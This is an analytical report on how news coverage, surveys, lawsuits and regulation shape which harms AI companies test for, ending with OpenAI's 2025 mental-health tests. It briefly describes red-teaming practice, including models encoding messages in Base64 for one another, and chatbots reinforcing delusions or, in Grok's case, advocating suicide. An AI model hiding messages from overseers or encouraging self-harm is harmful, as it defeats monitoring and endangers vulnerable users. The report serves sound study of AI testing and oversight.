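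Environmental damage was the least covered harm in the first study, but the second study includes it in its most covered category, so the second set of shares doesn't reveal that it was neglected. The way harms are grouped can therefore determine whether a gap in coverage is visible.

The second study also found that articles in the same category can cover quite different complaints. Discrimination and toxicity appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-wing American outlets and 24.9% from left-wing ones. The right-wing outlets wrote about chatbots biased against conservatives and about Google's Gemini depicting the founding fathers as people of colour. The left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and about an eight-months-pregnant woman whom police arrested after a false facial recognition match. A company responding to news about AI discrimination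 would need different tests depending on which outlets its staff read.

### Incident databases and the news

Much of the coverage of jobs and elections is about what AI might do. Incident databases, which risk assessors consult for evidence of actual harm, mostly record particular events. The harms in them are closer to what one would expect from news about crime and disasters.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs one of these databases, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It includes incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could have. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks attention to subjects such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes took up a growing share of the coverage, some came and went, and some declined.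 A theme's share can fall even when the number of stories about it rises. If those stories rose from 100 to 150 while the total rose from 1,000 to 3,000, the theme's share would fall from 10% to 5%.

The AI Incident Database is a separate project to which anyone can submit cases. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reported that its records of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while those involving human–computer interaction, including delusions after long chatbot conversations, rose. Records of malicious use, especially scams and disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022. Before 2023, self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems recorded most often. Since then, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered all three combined.

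These figures reflect news coverage at least as much as harm, because both databases get most of their cases from the news. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor finds its cases. A commercial service called Event Registry scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then pick out the incidents and hazards and describe each one using three articles, preferably from highly ranked outlets. The monitor adds further articles for only four days after an event. This works well for a crash or a leaked video, but when a chatbot gradually makes its users lonelier, there is no event to group articles around unless someone sues or publishes a study.

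The AI Incident Database also depends on the news, and on what its editors have time to look for. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 records that the project added between May and July 2026, including 27 on scams and impersonation, 25 on political influence, 11 on chatbots and self-harm, violence or delusion, and five on jobs, prices and profiling. Of the 25 political records, 14 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton, an editor of the database, had noticed reports of faked election videos there and searched back through the local press. He warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harms occur. A similar search would probably also find many cases in other countries that the international press seldom covers.

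Economic harm is the clearest example of a subject that the news covers but incident databases mostly miss. Economic risks appeared in about a quarter of the articles in the 27-country count, but only five of the 148 new records fall under economic harm. Incident databases leave out forecasts of mass unemployment because a forecast is not an incident, and when a company does cut staff, reporters can seldom show that AI was the cause.

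### How a common harm comes to look rare

Suppose that in one year chatbots give 100,000 people the wrong dose of a medicine, and propagandists make 200 fake videos of politicians. Most people who take the wrong dose recover or never connect their illness with the chatbot, so reporters hear of one case in 10,000. A fake video has to be public to work, and its target has good reason to complain, so reporters cover one in four. The news then contains 10 dosing errors and 50 fake videos. If the database picks up half of each, it holds five dosing errors and 25 fake videos.

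For each kind of harm, the expected number of records is

$$\text{records} = \text{events} \times \text{chance of a news report} \times \text{chance of inclusion in the database}$$

Dosing errors make up 99.8% of the events in this example but 17% of the records. Collecting more records in the same way, even for ten years, would make the 17% estimate more precise but would not correct it.

Trends can mislead for the same reason. If reporters became more interested in fake videos and covered half of them, the database would gain 25 records even though propagandists had made no more videos, while a doubling of dosing errors would add five. Atherton told Booth that the growth in recorded incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI, and that all the world's reporting is "a fraction of the lived realities of everybody experiencing AI harms". Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with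 MIT who studies the database, added that harms to privacy and rights are less obvious in any single incident but add up to a lot.

A company that uses these databases to decide what to test is largely following news coverage, though it may believe it is following the evidence on harm. To correct for this, it would need to know what share of each kind of harm gets reported. It can't learn that from the reports alone, so it would need another source, such as hospital records or a survey of users.

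### What people say worries them

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025, and 57% of them rated the risks of AI to society as high or very high. Pew asked this group to give their main reason in their own words. The most common answer, from 27%, was that AI would erode human abilities and connections. Another 18% mentioned the accuracy of information, and 17% mentioned a loss of human control. Open questions like this one are close to what McCombs and Shaw asked in Chapel Hill, because people answer with what is already on their minds, without suggestions from an interviewer.

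The kinds of harm that correspond to the public's most common worry got little coverage, appearing in 14.2% of articles in the first news count and 9.3% in the second. These percentages can't be compared directly with Pew's, because an article can mention several harms, while Pew asked for one main reason. The news counts also stop in October 2024, before any of these surveys. But the difference in rank is large, and the amount of coverage alone seems unlikely to explain why this worry ranked first.

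People may have noticed some of AI's problems in their own lives rather than in the news. Agenda-setting research would predict that the news has little influence on people's concern about problems they meet every day, and surveys of AI users fit this. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people*, a version of the chatbot Claude interviewed 80,508 of its users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears. Their most common concern was unreliability (27%), followed by jobs and the loss of human autonomy (22% each) and the decline of people's own thinking (16%), according to a summary of Anthropic's results. These people already used Claude and agreed to talk to it, so they don't represent the general public well. But Americans in a broader survey, Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), had similar complaints. Their main reasons for calling AI unsafe were inaccurate information, misuse by bad actors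 and too little control.

Public concern matches news coverage much more closely on jobs. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 73% of Americans under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. Among people aged 65 or over, the figure rose from 58% to 63%. In a survey by Futurion (2026), a Stockholm think tank, Swedes were most pessimistic about AI's effects on disinformation and unemployment. Both subjects are prominent in the news, though people may also hear about jobs from colleagues and employers.

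How concerned the public seems about privacy depends on how the question is worded. In Pew Research Center's *Americans largely think AI will make their personal information less secure* (2026), 71% of US adults agreed with the statement in the title, though privacy appeared in about 15% of articles in the six-country count. The survey question mentioned privacy, and many who agreed may never think about it unless asked. A company that used this figure to rank privacy above worry about human abilities, at 27%, would be comparing answers to two different kinds of question.

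General concern about AI has not kept pace with the number of recorded incidents. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of US adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026. Recorded incidents rose by about half each year from 2022 to 2024 and kept rising in 2025. Either the additional stories changed few minds, or they made already concerned people more worried, which this question doesn't measure.

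AI now competes with older issues for the public's attention. In a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First, just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. It ranked ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media, 2026).

Campaigners have begun to use such surveys to choose which harms to publicise. Seismic Foundation is a non-profit that wants the public to take action on AI. Its report *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe and identified the five groups closest to taking action. The report emphasises personal harms such as the erosion of relationships. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that campaigns about everyday harms can make AI a bigger political issue and create demand for regulation. If the strategy works, AI harms that people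 already worry about will get more news coverage, and it will be harder to get coverage for serious harms that few people have thought of.

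## How outside pressure changes what AI companies test

Consumer boycotts are useful for studying how bad publicity affects companies, because each one makes a public demand that the company either meets or doesn't. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), the management researcher Brayden King (not the King who ran the experiment on the timing of news) analysed corporate boycotts that major US newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a great deal of media attention, and this effect was larger for companies whose reputations had already declined. Most companies held out, however. The Scholars Strategy Network's profile *Brayden King* puts the share that conceded at 25%.

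Media coverage seems to work mainly by threatening a company's reputation. King, quoted by the Kellogg School of Management, says that boycotts during the civil rights movement succeeded by cutting profits, whereas more recent ones rely on damaging a company's image. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) gives the example of a campaign against Heinz, whose tuna fishing killed dolphins. The aim was to spoil Heinz's image as health-conscious and caring, and the director didn't pretend that the campaign would noticeably reduce the company's revenue.

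King's results don't prove that coverage causes concessions, since a serious complaint may both attract more reporters and be harder to reject. Newspapers had covered every boycott in the sample, so the results can't show how companies treat complaints that newspapers don't cover.

Companies can also respond to bad publicity without conceding anything. McDonnell and King studied 221 boycotts and found that the targeted companies publicised more of their good works, such as charity and environmental projects, with a larger increase when the boycott got more media attention. These announcements need not mention the complaint. Similarly, an AI company facing bad headlines could publish a statement about its commitment to safety and test nothing new. It could also do nothing. According to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, King has suggested that companies might do better to "wait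 it out", because a boycott may be in the news one day and gone the next.

### What developers publish about their models

Outsiders can't easily check how AI companies respond to pressure, because the companies publish only some of their tests. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) draws on 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model and 248 sources from after a release. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from people independent of the developer, 17 came from developers testing their own models, and 20 came from developers testing their own models alongside other companies'.

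The researchers scored each source from 0 to 3 on seven subjects. A 0 meant the source reported no evaluation of the subject, and a 1 meant a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias. A 2 meant a concrete result with little about the method, such as a benchmark score. A 3 meant enough detail for a reader to understand and interpret the result. The researchers scored environmental and financial costs slightly differently because these subjects involve hardware and resources and have few benchmarks.

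First-party reports scored 0.77 on average, and third-party evaluations scored 2.64. The 0.77 average seems to include reports that developers issued after release, since the study's quarterly figures for release reports alone average about 0.56. Part of the gap between first-party and third-party scores arises because the researchers searched for third-party papers by subject. A paper on bias is in the sample because it examines bias closely, while a developer's release report is included regardless of what it covers.

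The gap appeared in all seven subjects in a statistical analysis that accounted for differences between developers, countries and years. The log odds ratios ranged from −2.22 to −4.66. Since $e^{2.22} \approx 9$ and $e^{4.66} \approx 106$, a first-party report's odds of a higher score were about 9 to 106 times lower than a third-party source's. For example, if a third-party source has a 90% chance of giving at least a concrete result (odds of 9 to 1), odds nine times lower would give the developer's report a chance of about 50%.

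The table below shows average scores for the release reports, calculated from the study's quarterly figures. The averages cover 17 models from 2022 and 47 from the first nine months of 2025.

| Subject | All years | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content (hate speech, violence, offensive images) | 0.91 | 1.12 | 0.81 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
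| Environmental costs | 0.66 | 1.71 | 0.23 |
| Financial costs | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Privacy | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

Developers and third parties both covered sensitive content more consistently than any other topic. Only 15 of the 186 first-party reports (8.06%) covered moderation labour, meaning the working conditions of people who label data and review harmful material. Third parties seldom covered it either, presumably because they rely on the company or its labellers to disclose what the company pays.

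Reporting on environmental costs fell the most. Changes in the mix of developers over these years could explain some of the decline, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Meta, for example, reported its bias tests in detail for its early language models, including the first two versions of Llama, but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest release. Reports from Google and Anthropic showed similar trends.

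Companies may report less without testing less. A company that runs many bias tests but publishes none scores 0. The scores also measure how much detail a report contains, so a thorough description of a poor test can earn a 3. The researchers left out evaluations that companies ran with outside testers on dangers such as biological weapons, because those dangers fell outside the seven subjects. A company with a low average may still test heavily for them.

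### What developers say about the pressure they feel

To understand the gaps, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits that develop models. The sample is small, and few people outside Europe and North America responded, but the interviewees gave reasons that can't be learned from the scores.

Fear for the company's reputation came up as a reason to test for sensitive content. One interviewee said that companies focus on toxic output because it already has a place in their risk management, while bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to reputation. Another attributed the focus partly to ease of measurement, saying that people know more about sensitive content and how to measure it, while the other subjects are fairly nebulous.

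Companies can also protect their reputation by withholding information. An interviewee from a for-profit developer said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies avoid looking bad by not reporting on it. Whether a company tests for a harm or stays silent about it may depend on whether outsiders can discover it. Any user can send a reporter a screenshot of a racist answer, so a company benefits from finding the problem first. But only the company knows how much electricity it used to train a model, so it can avoid a bad headline by not publishing the figure. If this is right, public attention should increase testing most for harms that outsiders can observe, and may only make companies more secretive about the others.

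Customers reinforce the emphasis on embarrassing output, because businesses that buy access to a model worry about what it might produce under their name. One interviewee from a for-profit organisation said that evaluations often run only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics or are legally required. Evaluations of harms to people who are not customers, such as data labellers or those living near a power plant, are unlikely to help sell the product or affect business metrics.

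The same interviewee said that the company gave bias reasonable consideration but downplayed it because of "the current political climate", which suggests that some bias testing continues without publicity. But the political climate doesn't explain the wider trend well. The average bias score had already dropped to 0.23 in the third quarter of 2024, about a year before the interviews in September 2025. If companies in general were giving bias less attention for political reasons, the score should have fallen further, but it rose to 1.09 in the quarter of the interviews. That rise may not last, since the figure comes from only 11 models.

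Lawsuits can also either encourage or discourage testing. A legal complaint describes a particular failure in detail, so staff know what to test, and the prospect of damages gives managers a reason to pay for the test. But a written result can become evidence that the company knew of a danger and released the model anyway. Reuel and colleagues think that fear of legal trouble discourages disclosure, and they recommend safe harbours, legal protections for developers that report problems in good faith. They also mention that few developers have adopted standard forms for documenting training data, probably because the forms could reveal that data was used unlawfully.

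Staff may care about a harm without being able to do much about it. One interviewee called data and moderation labour "of the highest importance", and another said it deserved more attention, yet it had the lowest score of the seven subjects. A non-profit interviewee said there were too few researchers to do such evaluations.

Third parties mostly evaluated American models, followed by Chinese ones, and Reuel and colleagues attribute this to those models' popularity. A model that is widely used in one smaller country may therefore get little outside testing.

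### How OpenAI scopes a red-teaming exercise

Outside pressure affects testing only if it influences the people who plan the tests. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI plans external red teaming. Staff begin with threat modelling, which means identifying, analysing and prioritising possible dangers. For each area of testing, they try to specify the risk, who might be harmed and who or what poses the risk. In medicine, for instance, they suggest asking whether the model has become overconfident or invents more citations.

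Staff rank these areas by where early results suggest new abilities, which subjects have caused problems under content policies before, how people will probably use the model, and anything relevant in the wider context. Although headlines and opinion polls aren't on this list, public attention may still affect the plan without anyone mentioning it. Users or reporters exposed some of the earlier problems, and an approaching election would presumably count as context.

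The planners also choose the testers, who may vary in profession, education, age, gender, location and language. Some have experience attacking computer systems, while others know a field such as medicine or the politics of a region. OpenAI, for example, asked scientists to assess how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. The choice of testers limits what the exercise can find. A team of biologists who speak only English probably won't discover that the model gives worse advice in Swahili.

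OpenAI decides which version of the model the testers will use. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but it may behave quite differently from the finished product. Testing the released product gives the most realistic results, but by then the public is using it too. Testers looking for unknown risks often get open-ended instructions, while those checking a known danger may get a specified domain and a threat model. Testers commonly rate how risky each finding is.

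Testers can also lead a company to test for things that nobody outside it was asking about. Red teamers discovered that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text using formats such as Base64, which turns ordinary text into strings of letters and numbers. OpenAI then built tests of whether one model could encrypt a message and another could read it. Giving testers time to explore like this is expensive, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that organisations with fewer resources may be unable to do this kind of red teaming at scale.

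### When managers don't want to know

OpenAI's account describes how the company means to choose its tests, but what happens to the results depends on the rest of the organisation. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who were red teamers or worked closely with them, at technology companies and universities and on government projects. More than half had under a year of red-teaming experience, and some participants recruited others, so the group doesn't represent the industry. Their accounts are useful for the mechanisms they describe, but can't show how common those mechanisms are.

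Red teaming often started late. Eleven participants said it began after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes began just before release. A serious flaw found that late means costly rework and a delay, which gives managers a reason to hope that the red team finds nothing. Ren and colleagues call the result organisational resistance. One participant said that on the fifth day of an exercise, a manager hinted that the red team should let the defending blue team win to save trouble later.

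A participant who tested weather prediction software described a more serious case. The red team got into the system, paused the sensors that supplied it with data, and generated false reports of weather disasters. Managers at first thought the false reports might make good publicity on social media, but they eventually became furious and ordered the team to stop. The team had found a flaw in the system's basic design that the defenders could not fix. Junior red teamers may find such orders harder to resist. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers among the defenders.

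Familiarity can also narrow the tests, an effect Ren and colleagues call organisational inertia. Red teamers who work closely with a model's developers know how they trained it, and one participant said this leads testers towards predictable attacks. Another participant's manager discouraged attacks already described online, assuming the engineers had fixed those problems. If that assumption was wrong, a well-known fault could remain.

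Bringing in experts doesn't fully solve the problem, because they may know the subject but not how people use the product. A company building an AI therapy service consulted psychologists, who suggested standard questionnaires. The questionnaires themselves were fine, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them, and long ones made some users anxious, so the company shortened them. Another company surveyed users and found that older people who received a false disaster warning were unlikely to trust the technology again. Harms like these don't usually make the news, and the companies learned of them from users.

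Regulation had a more direct effect on the tests. One participant, an expert brought in to test a government project's chatbot, wrote prompts to see whether it would produce any of the four or five thousand sensitive keywords on a list. Government agencies had compiled the list with firms that monitor online content and public sentiment, so something like public attention, filtered by the state, determined the exact words in the test. A participant with a similar task at a social media company said the team's discussions did not go beyond the keywords it had received.

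This sort of rule encourages companies to do the minimum. An engineer at an online shopping company told Ren and colleagues that it would aim to be "the second least" compliant company in AI safety. The engineer thought that regulators were unlikely to single the company out, and that being the safest would make the product worse for customers. This plan works only while some competitor is less compliant. If every company followed it, each would try to stay slightly ahead of the least compliant, and standards might slowly rise. But if enforcement is weak, even the least compliant company has little to fear.

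### Harms that experts choose for their severity

Companies choose some tests independently of complaints. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It focuses most on three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, which could make new dangers appear faster than people can control them.

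A danger must meet five criteria to get this treatment. There must be a plausible way for AI to cause the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of 2021. Its effects must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

For biological weapons, experts write tests that cover five stages, from having the idea to releasing the agent. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could give someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI must then put sufficient safeguards in place before releasing the model. A higher threshold, "Critical", requires safeguards even during development. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, describes the first model to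 reach the Critical threshold, which it did because it can find and exploit unknown security flaws without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise the framework, so the rules may soon change.

Other companies have similar policies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes how the first version of Anthropic's policy matched levels of AI capability with the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. The version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July also provides for risk reports and external reviews of them.

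OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is good evidence that what AI companies test doesn't simply follow the news. The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks and weapons. In the count of AI harms in the news up to October 2024, the most common category included political deception and elections. Yet OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks in April 2025, explaining that it did not meet the criteria and that many of its dangers needed society-wide solutions. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and by investigating misuse.

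Severity doesn't completely explain the list either. Nuclear weapons are at least as destructive as cyberattacks, but OpenAI moved them to a secondary list, partly because it can't fully study them without classified information. Because OpenAI requires a danger to be measurable, ease of testing affects even this list. OpenAI was also tracking weapons and cyberattacks before it published the five criteria, so the criteria may partly justify choices that its staff and advisers had already made.

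The criteria also exclude some harms that could kill many people. Suppose a chatbot's slightly wrong medical advice causes 5,000 deaths over several years. That is enough deaths to count as severe, but the danger would probably fail the last two criteria, because people got bad medical advice long before 2021, the deaths are spread out, and the company can correct the model once it discovers the fault. A framework that experts designed around severity would therefore probably miss this harm, as the news tends to.

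### How the law makes priorities last

A company can drop a voluntary priority when it likes, as OpenAI did with persuasion, but a law makes this harder. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to this law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

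Experts and companies chose most of these priorities before legislators turned similar lists of dangers into legal duties. According to GovAI, the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The timing suggests that the law doesn't explain well why OpenAI began testing for biological weapons, but does explain why it would continue if everyone lost interest. Dropping those tests could now put the company in breach of the law, and only legislators can remove the duty, even if reporters stop writing about the danger or new managers don't share their predecessors' worries.

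A law can also put a harm on a company's list without producing much safety data about it. OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework, but a similar category, harmful manipulation, appears in the document it wrote to meet legal requirements, most likely because of the law. OpenAI calls its approach to this category, which includes election interference, exploratory. It believes that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories, but not yet for this one.

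Under these rules, a news story can still lead to an investigation and, if the incident is serious enough, a report to the authorities. OpenAI says it may learn of a safety incident from the press, as well as from automated monitoring, user reports and employee warnings.

The legal framework also emphasizes sudden disasters, but its threshold is lower than that of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, while OpenAI's framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. A cyberattack on a hospital network that killed 60 patients would meet the legal threshold, but the separate deaths of 60 people over a year after talking to a chatbot would not. Some other pressure must therefore have led OpenAI to add mental health tests in 2025.

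## Chatbots and suicide: new tests after news coverage and lawsuits

In late August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had killed himself sued OpenAI, and two months later the company announced new mental health tests. News coverage and lawsuits are the obvious possible causes, but OpenAI had trained its models to handle talk of self-harm since 2023 and had begun some of the work behind the new tests before the lawsuit. Judging how much difference public attention made depends a good deal on when each piece of work began.

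### The events of 2025

Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models not to give instructions for self-harm and to respond with sympathy. ChatGPT also directs users who express suicidal intent to a crisis line. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that its first measures had prioritised acute self-harm, though some people experience other kinds of distress. It gave the example of a user who hasn't slept for two nights, feels invincible and says they can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as play and encourage it with curious questions.

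By then, another company's chatbots had been in the news. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Torney (2025) cites a New York Times article of 23 October 2024 about a teenager's suicide and Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. Character.AI introduced parental controls in March 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published on 4 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. More than 90 doctors in over 30 countries had already helped the company write scoring guides for complex conversations with many messages. OpenAI released GPT-5 the same month and said in its documentation that it was working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress.

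Publicity about ChatGPT itself grew quickly that August. Axios recounts that a mother wrote in the New York Times that her 29-year-old daughter had asked ChatGPT for help with her suicide note. In the last week of the month, the 16-year-old's parents sued, and the Wall Street Journal reported that a man had killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions.

OpenAI described its safeguards in a blog post on 26 August, the day the New York Times published an article about a suicidal teenager who had confided in ChatGPT. It had planned to wait until after its next major update, but published sooner because of "recent heartbreaking cases". OpenAI also admitted that the safeguards could weaken in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might name a crisis line when a user first mentioned suicide but give a harmful answer many messages later.

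A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out the company's plans for the next 120 days. OpenAI would send some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before answering, and would introduce parental controls within a month. It stressed that the work had "already been underway". OpenAI released the parental controls in September and updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October. On 27 October, it announced that it would test all future models for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide.

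### What the new tests measure

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the two new test sets. The emotional reliance set checks whether the model breaks OpenAI's policies on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The mental health set checks its answers to users who may have isolated delusions, psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (a state of extreme energy and confidence). Another language model grades the answers, and the score is the share that follow the policies.

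OpenAI ran the new test sets and its existing self-harm tests on the models from before and after the October update. The last column below shows how much the failure rate fell.

| Test set | 15 August version | 3 October version | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new) | 0.273 | 0.926 | 90% |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 0.507 | 0.976 | 95% |
| Self-harm: intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | 47% |
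| Self-harm: instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | 44% |

OpenAI fills these tests with hard cases, so the score of 0.273 doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandled nearly three-quarters of all such conversations in August. The large gains probably also exaggerate the improvement users would have noticed, because OpenAI used the same taxonomies to teach the model how to answer and to measure its progress.

Clinicians found a smaller improvement. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared answers to difficult mental health conversations for OpenAI and judged that the October model gave 39% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o. One would expect a bigger gain than in the automated test, since OpenAI considered even the first GPT-5 better than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. The conversations may have differed, but the automated grader may also have accepted answers that a psychiatrist would not. Judging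 these answers is hard for people too, as the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI estimated that real conversations had 65% fewer undesired answers than in August, a reduction between the two test results.

The same update gives limited evidence on whether the mental health work displaced other safety work. Of the nine other categories of forbidden content that OpenAI tested, eight improved and one, extremism, fell from 0.933 to 0.925. Accuracy on short factual questions also fell slightly, from 0.46 to 0.44. The mental health work doesn't seem to have made the model much worse in the other areas tested. These scores can't show which other tests the staff would have written if they hadn't been working on mental health.

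### From percentages to people

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Tech.eu reported that month that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so the percentages correspond to at least:

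- 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania
- 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning or intent
- 1.2 million with signs of emotional reliance.

Some people belong to more than one group, so the combined number could be from 1.2 million to about 3 million. These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because many would have been in distress without it and some presumably got a good answer.

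When a condition is this rare, even a low rate of false alarms can inflate the count substantially. If 400,000 of the 800 million users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI's system detects 80% of them, it correctly flags 320,000. If it also wrongly flags three in every 10,000 of the other users, that adds about 240,000. The total would match OpenAI's 560,000, but more than four in ten of those people would have been flagged wrongly. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough of the real cases, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

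By these estimates, emotional reliance was as common as suicidal planning, but only suicide had long been part of OpenAI's standard tests. Severity explains that difference well enough, but it explains less well why OpenAI waited until 2025 to include psychosis and mania. OpenAI said it chose them because they are relatively common emergencies with intense and serious symptoms. That was just as true in 2023, although ChatGPT had fewer users then.

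### Whether attention caused the change

The lawsuit can't have started the work, because OpenAI had already admitted the problem and recruited doctors by 4 August. OpenAI could also measure the problem to some extent, and on 26 August it reported that GPT-5 gave poor answers in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. Such measurements became a standard part of testing each new model only in October.

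But work that began before the lawsuit could still have been a response to public attention, since the press had been covering chatbots and suicide for more than nine months by then. OpenAI's own explanation for its 26 August post is good evidence that publicity affected at least the timing of what it told the public. The number of clinicians involved also rose from more than 90 in early September to more than 170 by late October. Most plausibly, the publicity of August 2025 sped up and enlarged an existing project, though it is unclear how much later or smaller the tests would have been without it.

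OpenAI has access to its users' conversations, so its staff might have noticed the problem themselves and added the tests even without the news coverage and lawsuits. But the small OpenAI team that looks through users' messages for disturbing material can't keep up with it all, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. Automated searches need someone to decide what to look for, and Luke Nicholls, a psychology doctoral student who has tested chatbots with simulated delusional users, told 404 Media that he didn't think the companies had anticipated these harms.

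Dated internal records would help to settle whether OpenAI's own data or public attention was the main cause of the new tests. If OpenAI had drafted the test sets and estimated the number of users in distress before reporters took an interest, its data would look like the main cause. If the estimates existed but nobody acted on them until August, public attention would look like the main cause. The lawsuits might reveal such records. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that a court had combined a number of these cases into a single proceeding in California, and that lawyers intended to file more.

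Chatbot harms involving eating disorders have received less publicity than those involving suicide. OpenAI knew the subject mattered by September 2025, when it announced that it was adding eating disorder specialists to its network of doctors. However, its alerts to parents covered suicide and self-harm first, and did not cover eating disorders until September 2026. Publicity could explain that order, but so could a judgement that suicide is more urgent.

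The timing of other companies' changes also suggests a response to public attention. Character.AI introduced parental controls about five months after the New York Times article on its chatbots. OpenAI introduced its own about a month after it was sued and nearly a year after that article, although it had begun building features for families earlier in 2025. A company may take a lawsuit against itself more seriously than one against a competitor. Meta told Education Week (2025) that it had introduced important updates for teenagers after researchers tested its chatbot, and that it trained its AI not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with them in age-inappropriate ways. Parental controls and product updates are only indirect evidence about tests, which companies can change without telling anyone.

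Public attention doesn't affect all companies equally, even though their developers can all read the same headlines. In April 2026, Nicholls and other researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London published a study of five models' answers to a simulated user with symptoms of psychosis. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recognised the warning signs, while xAI's Grok advocated suicide, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness' as New AI Safety Tests*. Nicholls told 404 Media that Anthropic and OpenAI had put real effort into the problem, but that companies were under pressure to release models quickly and not all of them made time for this kind of testing.

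### Fewer dangerous answers, but help with risky tasks

The best evidence on how models changed comes from Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies AI behaviour. It created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania and had them talk to 77 versions of eight developers' models, dating from May 2024 to July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic helped make the simulated users more realistic by supplying anonymous information about how people talk to their chatbots. Automated judges scored the more than 50,000 resulting conversations for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with over 30 clinical experts.

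The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped users reach human support. The newest ones reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce could test the oldest models only through the developer interface, so it couldn't measure any extra protection the apps gave ordinary users at the time.

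The improvement extended well beyond OpenAI, so lawsuits against that company can't fully explain it. Other companies may have worried that they would be sued next. Newer models may also handle these conversations better because they are better at understanding what users mean, in which case some of the improvement would have happened without any news coverage.

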